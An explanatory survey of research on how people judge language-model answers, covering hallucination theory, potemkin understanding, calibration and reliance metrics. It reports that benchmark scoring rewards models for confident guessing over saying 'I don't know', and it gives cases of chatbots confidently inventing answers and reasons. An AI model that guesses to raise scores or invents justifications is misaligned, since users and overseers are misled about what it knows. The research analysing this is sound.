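# Perceived and Actual Competence of Language Models: How Well People Judge AI Answers and How the Gap Is Measured

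## Why is a fluent answer so easily taken for a knowledgeable one?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer a fragment at a time. People use models through chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to look things up, draft letters, write software and ask about their health. A model's *perceived competence* is how capable people believe it is. Its *demonstrated competence* is how well it does when someone scores its answers against a known standard. The two can differ, partly because of *fluency*. Almost everything a current model writes is smooth, well formed and natural to read, even when the content is false.

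By late 2026 the strongest language models produce computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, but their competence is uneven. A model can be far ahead of its user on one question and wrong on the next, in the same assured prose, so users may struggle to tell where its competence ends.

### Where the fluency comes from

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes the first stage, pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in a massive amount of web text from the tokens before it. Developers compare each prediction with the actual next token and use the error to adjust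 the model's many internal numbers. Further training, called post-training, then tunes the model towards useful and accurate answers, often using people's ratings.

Pretraining works best on whatever recurs. The rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb turns up on every page of the training text. A private person's birthday may turn up once, in an obituary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this contrast into a theorem. They start from a simpler task, sorting candidate responses into valid and invalid ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can do the sorting, because one can count a response as valid whenever its probability is above a cutoff. They then prove that, roughly,

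share of generated responses that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of responses that the model sorts wrongly.

The exact version of the bound subtracts two correction terms. They are small when the possible wrong answers far outnumber the right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. No pattern links names to dates, so a model whose training text lacks a person's birthday cannot distinguish the right date from the wrong ones and makes errors. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

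The theorem assumes that every sentence in the training text is true, so bad data cannot fully explain false answers. It applies only to pretraining, and later training reduces the error rate.

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that language models guess instead of answering "I don't know" largely because of how tests are scored. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three times in four. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. This scoring clearly rewards guessing, but it is harder to establish how much of the confident guessing in everyday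 products comes from test scores and how much from other parts of training.

### Good form, doubtful content

A 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives two made-up examples, the valid statement "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and the error "There are 3 L's in SPELL". Their grammar, spelling and tone are equally good, so a reader has to count the letters to tell which is wrong.

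Real models have made the same kind of mistake. In 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. The model processes tokens rather than letters, so spelling a word correctly and counting its letters are separate problems for it. The error looks so strange because these are practically the same problem for a literate adult.

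Readers can easily check a count of letters, but other errors are harder to spot. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek began "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Anyone who sees the three answers together will suspect an error, but a user normally sees only one.

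Mahowald and colleagues distinguish between formal and functional linguistic competence. *Formal linguistic competence* is getting the form of a language right, which includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. *Functional linguistic competence* is using language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people mean, none of which is specific to language.

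The distinction between fluency and knowledge comes from neuroscience. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia keep speaking while they forget facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. So the two can separate in humans, but only through illness. Some critics object that this reading of the evidence relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others doubt that the two kinds of competence can be separated at all, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle acknowledge in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025).

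Language models learned to write well-formed sentences early. GPT-2, a small model by current standards, could already write "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatically faultless but almost meaningless. Functional competence came later and unevenly. Models have since overcome the particular failures that Mahowald and colleagues listed, such as GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, and Hanna and colleagues note that post-training has markedly improved reasoning. The distinction between form and functional competence still matters because, if a model writes well on every question, the quality of its writing cannot help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

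It is less clear whether the split also exists inside the models. Hanna and colleagues looked in five models for the "circuit" behind each of ten tasks, meaning the small part of the network that is enough to do the task. Circuits for formal tasks shared little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also shared little with one another, which would be unexpected if a single part of the model handled language. However, a circuit found for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Users need to know only about the difference in behaviour, which exists whether or not there is a matching split inside the model.

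### Why the same inference works on people

People learn to take fluency for knowledge from dealing with other people, and the habit is reasonable. What a person says normally draws on what they know and want, so listeners use it to infer what is in the speaker's mind. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to extend this habit to the assumption that anyone good at language must be good at thinking.

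Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished, articulate prose used to take education and editing, so it was an imperfect but real sign of competence. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is hard to fake. People can now produce such prose with almost no effort by using a language model.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) shows how a signal of this kind became unreliable. On the freelancing site Freelancer.com, workers apply for small coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. The study measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a price cut of $26 did, where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers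 because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether a worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted whether the workers they hired would complete the work. In proposals written with the site's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort.

Tailoring differs from fluency, so the comparison is loose, but the case suggests that people can learn to discount a signal that is no longer reliable. However, an employer finds out whether the job got done, while someone who asks a chatbot a question may never learn whether the answer was right. Without that feedback, people seem unlikely to stop mistaking fluency for knowledge.

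Psychologists have also found a more automatic tendency: people more readily believe statements that are easy to process. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to AI-written text and call it the "Fluency Trap". When the 81 participants in their experiment got no cue about the evidence behind a text, they gave fluent fabrications an average score of 6.28 and accurate texts 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce. The prose alone gave these participants little basis for telling the two apart, though one experiment of this size cannot show that readers never see a difference.

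### An early precedent

People credited computers with understanding long before computers could write well. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT developed ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, between 1964 and 1966 (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes its simple method in a few pages. The program scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by copying whatever words came between "you" and "me" into a stock reply. If it found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

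The best-known version of Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. He chose the role because a therapist can ask about something basic without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and Weizenbaum saw that they were supplying the background knowledge and insight they attributed to the program.

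Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think that current models intensify it. They report an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that lasting longer does not make the impression more accurate. That seems right, but the comparison with ELIZA is also misleading, because current models have a great deal of knowledge about the world. ELIZA had none, so users who credited it with any were mistaken, whereas users of a current model have to work out how much knowledge it has and on which subjects.

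### Three different judgements

People who ask how good a chatbot is can mean several things. The narrowest question is whether a particular answer is right. A user can sometimes check that without forming a view of the model, by counting the letters in a word, running the code or looking up the reference.

People also judge from a fluent answer what else the model can do. Experience with humans is a poor guide here, because related human abilities usually occur together. Few would expect someone who writes a good legal memo to invent the cases in it. But lawyers have filed a brief with six non-existent citations produced by a language model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite this incident in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and warn that a tool that will attempt any task encourages the illusion that it is competent at everything.

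The accuracy of an answer can also depend on the software around the model, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds the model's prompts, processes its answers and connects it to tools such as web search. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None searched the web, and they gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong. The question might have been easy with a search tool. The user may not be able to tell from the prose whether the model looked the answer up.

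The remaining judgement is whether the model understands what it writes. Freire and colleagues insist on separating what a system can be seen to do from claims about the capacity behind it, and testing for understanding takes more than marking an answer right or wrong. Many users don't need to settle this question. Someone deciding whether to take a suggested dose needs to know that the dose is correct. But the judgements affect each other, and a person who feels understood by a chatbot may well expect it to be right about the dose.

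### Trust, reliance and confidence

*Trust* is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on what the system produced. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the same distinction, between an attitude under uncertainty and a choice. High reliance does not always mean high trust because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A hurried programmer may accept code from a model that she would rate poorly on a questionnaire.

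*Over-reliance* is accepting an answer that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of *appropriate reliance* that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The harm from over-reliance depends heavily on the model's error rate. A reader who accepts every answer will accept two errors in a hundred answers from a model that is right 98% of the time, and fifty from a model that is right half the time.

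*Confidence* is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. *Human confidence* is a person's estimate, and *model confidence* is one that the model states or that researchers read from its internals. Confidence has good *calibration* when it matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

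A reader can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. One reader rates every answer as 70% likely to be right. He is perfectly calibrated, but his ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another reader gives 95% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one. Her average rating is 92%, so she is badly overconfident, but she could use her ratings to pick out the 30 answers that need checking.

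## How do researchers test whether a correct answer reflects understanding?

Scoring the two readers' ratings requires knowing which 70 of the 100 answers were right, and this is easy to check for short factual questions. Working out what a right answer shows about the model's next answer is harder, and researchers disagree about how to test this and whether to call the result "understanding".

### Competence and performance

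In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A tired person may garble a sentence in a language she knows perfectly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to exams, where a student may pass by cheating without knowing the material, or know it well but panic and fail. A model's test score is performance by these definitions, and researchers have to infer the model's competence from it.

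The same paper argues that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to ask whether a language model's good score hides incompetence, and rarely to ask whether a model that scores badly has the ability anyway. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that a failure should count as evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. For example, tokenization explains the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK, so that mistake is poor evidence that a model cannot count. The rule is sensible but easy to abuse, because someone determined to defend a model can find an excuse for almost any failure.

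*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests judging a model's competence by the probabilities it assigns to text, and treating its replies to prompts as performance. For example, a researcher could compare the probabilities of "the dogs are" and "the dogs is" instead of asking the model which one is grammatical. This method suits grammar better than medicine, and it requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. Most researchers therefore vary the task and check whether the model still succeeds.

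### Why an exam works on people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways. A teacher can test whether a student understands haiku without showing the student every possible poem. A student who believes that the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

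The formal version starts with the set X of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that a human might hold. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of questions with this property:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

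A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers. This guarantee covers only human interpretations (F_h). If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages, and call each text the model gets wrong a *potemkin*. Exams written for people are valid tests of models if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

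Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked what an ABAB rhyming scheme is, GPT-4o correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o supplied "soft", which sounds closer to "frost" and "lost". When asked separately whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it appeared to recognise that they do not rhyme. A person who could state the rule and hear the mismatch would presumably have chosen a word that fits, such as "about".

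### The potemkin rate

To count such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Each model then had to use the concept by classifying examples as genuine or not, generating an example that met extra constraints, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit.

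The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong on concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, the researchers double this share so that random guessing gives a rate of 1 on average. If a model defines slant rhyme correctly but then mislabels three of ten word pairs, its error rate is 30% and its potemkin rate is 0.6.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. This table shows the share of their answers that were wrong after a correct definition. The classification figures were originally doubled, so they are halved here.

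| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published overall rate for classification is 0.55, which is easy to misread as failure on more than half the questions.

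Results also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9% of the game theory examples and 41% of the examples of psychological biases. The psychological examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. In game theory, Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task that was counted, but the tasks were demanding. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of outcomes in which no player could gain without another losing. Someone who understands that idea well could still get the table wrong.

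The biggest gap in the study is that no people took the tests. Within the framework, a person who passes a keystone has a potemkin rate of zero by definition. Whether being able to define a concept really is a keystone for people is an empirical question. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that others can give examples of something they could not define. Its author also dislikes the doubling, but thinks people would probably not fail 20–30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. (The reply halves the generation and editing rates too, which Mancoridis and colleagues had never doubled, so its figures for those tasks are too low.)

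Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. They simulated a stricter keystone, in which a model had to give a correct definition and several correct classifications to be credited with understanding the concept. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. They also identified errors that no one who understood the concept would make. These checks make it hard to attribute the results entirely to a weak keystone, but they don't replace a comparison with humans.

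Researchers also tested whether the models were consistently wrong or simply inconsistent. Each of nine models wrote examples and non-examples of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one fitted the concept. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, under 2%. But o3-mini did badly on an automated test in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, with its grade differing from the expected one about a third of the time. In this test, models also had to plant subtle errors in their answers, and a badly planted error could count as a conceptual failure, so it is hard to know how many of these mismatches reflect a failure to understand the concept.

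### Making something and understanding it

An older study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023), did include people. It starts from the observation that expert work is usually harder for people to produce than to understand. Its hypothesis is that if a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person will be clearly better at understanding it.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks in two forms. In one, the model wrote an answer and human workers judged it. In the other, it had to choose the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at writing answers and lost to them at choosing. The gap widened when the wrong options became subtler. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% against obviously wrong alternatives and 19% against subtly wrong ones,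 while people stayed accurate.

In another experiment, the models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. People answered questions about the models' text more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would do even better on their own writing.

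These results come from 2023 models, so the scores should not be assumed to apply to current ones. The proposed explanation may be less dated: training directly rewards a model for producing text like its examples, and rewards understanding only where it helps the model produce such text.

### Rewording the question

An easier check is to change a question slightly and see whether the model still answers correctly. This can catch the failure Mahowald and colleagues describe, in which some models appeared to judge whether one sentence followed from another but were relying on words the two sentences shared. When researchers removed the overlap, performance could fall to chance.

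In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) altered definitions from an international standard. They cut a necessary phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter, or swapped a key word for a related one. They then asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge 4,618 original definitions and the same number of altered ones. Most models caught the alterations but also rejected many of the originals, sometimes inventing reasons. Ejaz and colleagues had expected the models to approve the originals, which were probably in their training data, and to miss the alterations. Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient, noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway.

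If the researchers had tested only altered definitions, most of these models would have looked expert, because a model that rejects every definition catches every error. The test therefore needs unaltered definitions too. Some rejections of those may still be fair, because a standard's wording can be terse or clumsy, and a competent engineer might also object to it.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a much stricter test. It specifies a family of problems in advance, here elementary ordering problems, and tests whether a model succeeds across the whole family. Even strong models failed, although they did reasonably well up to some level of complexity. The paper concludes that a better score can mean that a model succeeds over a wider range of problems without having mastered the family. This is a useful warning about benchmarks, but people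 also lose track of long ordering problems even though they know what "before" means. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance is partly meant to keep us from mistaking such errors for a lack of understanding.

### Newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), co-written by one of the original Potemkin researchers, is the closest thing to a retest of the Potemkin results. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether its own output had that property. For example, it rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to solve it. This tests whether a model agrees with itself, so it doesn't directly measure the potemkin rate.

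Two of the tests closely resemble the 2025 check for inconsistency. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. On the 2025 scale, where 0 is perfect, these are inconsistency scores of 0.11 and 0.33, and their average, 0.22, is the same as the 2025 average. The exact match is a coincidence, because the concepts and most of the models differ, but there is no sign that the inconsistency had gone away. Newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.91 on the two tests, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69.

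Consistency was also a poor guide to correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the consistency scores with a collection of doctor-confirmed clinical mistakes by language models. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. The comparison included only ten models, and within any one model, consistency did not predict which concepts would lead to mistakes. Much of the effect came from a single test, in which a model had to identify its own reasoning as incomplete. A model that tends to approve any text it is given would look consistent on many of these tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this tendency from actual consistency.

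*The Counterexample Game* (2026) uses a method closer to what philosophers do. One model proposes a definition, a second looks for a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. The second model often failed to find a valid counterexample. When it did find one, the first often just added another exception to a long list, which reflected no better grasp of the concept. Like the Potemkin study, this one had no human comparison group.

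### Knowing an answer and hitting on it

All these tests change the question. Another approach is to ask the same question again, since a model picks its words partly at random and may give a different answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MSQA*, out of concern that a model fluent in Thai will seem to know about Thailand even if it doesn't. They used 1,064 questions about local history, customs, beliefs and language. Native speakers wrote the questions in 11 languages from local sources, and each has one short, checkable answer.

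Twenty-one models answered every question five times. The best, Gemini-3.1-Pro, was fully correct 67.9% of the time, and GPT-5.5 came second with 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct only 39.5% of the time, but it gave no definite answer 38.8% of the time, so it was wrong about half as often as GPT-5.5. On a score that combines correctness with how often a model answers, Claude Opus 4.7 got 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese, a gap that readers could not have predicted from the quality of its Chinese.

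For some models, Chen and colleagues also sampled up to 32 answers to each question and scored the best and worst answers separately. These scores can distinguish models that have the same accuracy on a single try. Suppose two models each get 50% of questions right, but the first always gets the same half right and the other half wrong, while the second has an even chance on every try. With eight tries per question, the first model scores 50% on both its best and worst answers. The second scores 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, on its best answers and 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, on its worst.

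The real models fell between these extremes. Gemini-3.1-Pro's best answers scored well above its single answers, and the gap between its best and worst answers was wide, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "stochastic competence". On questions where a model had little knowledge, even the best of many answers was usually wrong. A high best-of-32 score is also little use to someone who cannot tell which of the 32 answers is right. The models' confidence ratings didn't help much, since for most models, answers rated above 90% confidence were right between 20% and 50% of the time.

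The researchers made the questions hard on purpose. They tested them on three models and often revised or replaced the ones that were too easy, so the scores are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which ranked first, also graded the answers against reference answers, so the grading may have favored it. Most of MSQA tests facts, which the Potemkin framework does not count as concepts because no general rule follows from them. Repeated sampling can show that a model reliably knows the name of a ritual, but not that it understands the ritual's purpose.

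### Does any of this measure understanding?

Some researchers think that understanding means using a concept consistently across many tasks, and that it comes in degrees. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have "functional understanding" in limited domains, because they generalise systematically and reason in several steps. It argues that they lack the experiential understanding people have, for which a body and continuous learning matter. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to picking a task that people pass and models fail, then concluding that models lack the whole ability. It concludes only that it is too early to rule understanding out.

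This is a fair criticism of the Potemkin definition, which counts a model as having a concept only if it agrees with the correct interpretation on every relevant text. By that standard, a psychologist who was outvoted about a Reddit post does not understand the bias in question. A model that misclassifies a quarter of the examples has a serious weakness, but that is far from having no understanding of the concept.

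Others think understanding requires something that no written test could demonstrate. Freire and colleagues review several such views. The cognitive scientists Yildirim and Paul grant that models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not concepts grounded in the world as human ones are. Some of their colleagues reply that models know nothing in the human sense, and other critics hold that reasoning depends on having a body and a social life. For people with these views, a potemkin rate of zero would not show that a model understands. The high rates aren't really evidence for these views either, since their defenders would hold them whatever the rate.

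A more modest reading is that the tests measure reliability and that researchers should not use them to draw conclusions about understanding. Freire and colleagues treat failures of this kind as limits on how robust performance is and how well it transfers to new tasks. Mancoridis and Hitzig likewise describe self-consistency as a "behavioral signature" of a model. This reading leaves the interesting question of whether the model understands unanswered, but it is enough for comparing what people believe about a model with what the model can do.

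Comparing perceived with actual competence requires scoring the tasks people expect the model to do. Suppose a reader sees a model define strict dominance correctly and expects it to recognise examples. If only definitions were scored, the models in the Potemkin study would get 94% and the reader's confidence would seem justified. But those models got about a quarter of the examples wrong. Separate experiments test how people generalise from one answer to another.

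## How is the gap between perceived and actual competence measured?

Researchers can score a model's answers and compare the scores with what people believed about the answers or with how much people relied on them. Beliefs are easier to collect because a researcher only has to show someone a question and the model's answer, then ask how likely the answer is to be right. To measure reliance properly, the researcher also needs to know what the person would have answered without the model.

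### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Three readers, who don't know which six, estimate the probability that each answer is right. Reader A gives every answer 0.9, and Reader B gives every answer 0.6. Reader C gives 0.8 to six answers, five of them right, and 0.3 to the other four, one of them right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is a measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

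ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

Reader A's answers all fall in one bin, so her error is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.30. Reader B's error is zero. Reader C's is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.83| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.25|, or about 0.04.

*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is a measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

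AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For Readers A and B every pair is a tie, so both score 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Reader C puts 15 pairs in the right order, ties 8 and gets one backwards, for an AUC of (15 + 4) ÷ 24 = 0.79.

Like the earlier reader who rated every answer 70%, Reader B is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. If each reader has time to check four answers, Reader B will find 1.6 of the four errors on average, while Reader C can find three by checking the answers she rated 0.3.

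The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUC.

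| | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Reader B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Reader C | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied ECE and AUC to both people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. They call the difference in calibration the *calibration gap* and the difference in discrimination the *discrimination gap*. If a model's confidence matched Reader C's ratings and its user's confidence matched Reader A's, the calibration gap would be 0.26 and the discrimination gap 0.29.

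ECE does not show whether a reader overrates or underrates the model. A reader who gave all ten answers 0.3 would have an ECE of 0.30, the same as Reader A, although he underrates the model and she overrates it. ECE also depends on the bins. The earlier reader who gave 95% to each of 70 right answers and 85% to each of 30 wrong ones has an ECE of 0.29 with ten equal bins. With five, all her ratings fall into one bin and her ECE drops to 0.22. When each person rates only a few dozen answers, researchers may have to pool everyone's ratings, as Steyvers and colleagues did for ECE. One person's overconfidence can then cancel out another's underconfidence.

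AUC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Someone who gave every right answer 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01 would get a perfect score. Ties also matter, because people like round numbers and so often give different answers the same rating. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, which would put Readers A and B at 0 and Reader C at 0.63. AUCs from two studies may therefore not be comparable if the studies handle ties differently.

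The Brier score is harder to game than ECE. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get an ECE of zero by stating it for every answer, as Reader B did, but people get their best expected Brier score by giving their honest probability for each answer. However, the Brier score combines calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones into a single number. The reader who gave right answers 95% and wrong answers 85% separated them perfectly, yet her score of 0.22 is slightly worse than the 0.21 of the reader who rated everything 70%. The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who states the model's overall accuracy for every answer gets 0.24 if the model is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, without being any better at judging answers.

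### Scoring behaviour

A confidence rating costs nothing, and a person who says 70% may still go along with the answer. Many experiments therefore record decisions. The two simplest measures are

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI's ÷ decisions that differed from the AI's at first

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found each of these two measures in eight of them. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right.

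Suppose Dina, Emil and Faye each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, see a model's answers, and then answer again. Alone, each of them gets 60 right, and the model gets 70. On 50 questions the person and the model agree from the start, and 40 of those shared answers are right. On another 30 only the model is right, and on the remaining 20 only the person is. Each person switches to the model's answer on 20 of the 50 disagreements, so all three have an agreement fraction of 70% and a switch fraction of 40%. Their results are very different:

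| | Switches to right advice (out of 30) | Switches to wrong advice (out of 20) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Emil | 15 | 5 | 70% |
| Faye | 0 | 20 | 40% |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that separate these cases:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

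relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals to switch to wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Dina has a RAIR of 0.67 and an RSR of 1. Emil has a RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.75, and Faye scores 0 on both. A perfect user would score 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

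Both ratios leave out the questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If Emil and the model both begin with "yes" and Emil ends with "yes", we can't tell whether he relied on the model or on himself. An older approach counts every wrong answer that a person accepts, including those the person would have given anyway. In the review, ten studies used the older approach and ten used the Schemmer ratios, so "over-reliance" can mean different quantities. Suppose Emil ends up with the model's wrong answer on 15 of the 30 questions it got wrong. His over-reliance rate is 50% under the older approach. Under Schemmer's, it is 25%, because he gave up his right answer on 5 of the 20 questions that he first got right and the model got wrong. Under the formula in the review's appendix, which divides those 5 cases by all 50 disagreements, it would be 10%.

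Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The advice came from an older kind of text classifier, not a language model. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the advice had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. The researchers took the RSR to mean that people were fairly good at recognising wrong advice.

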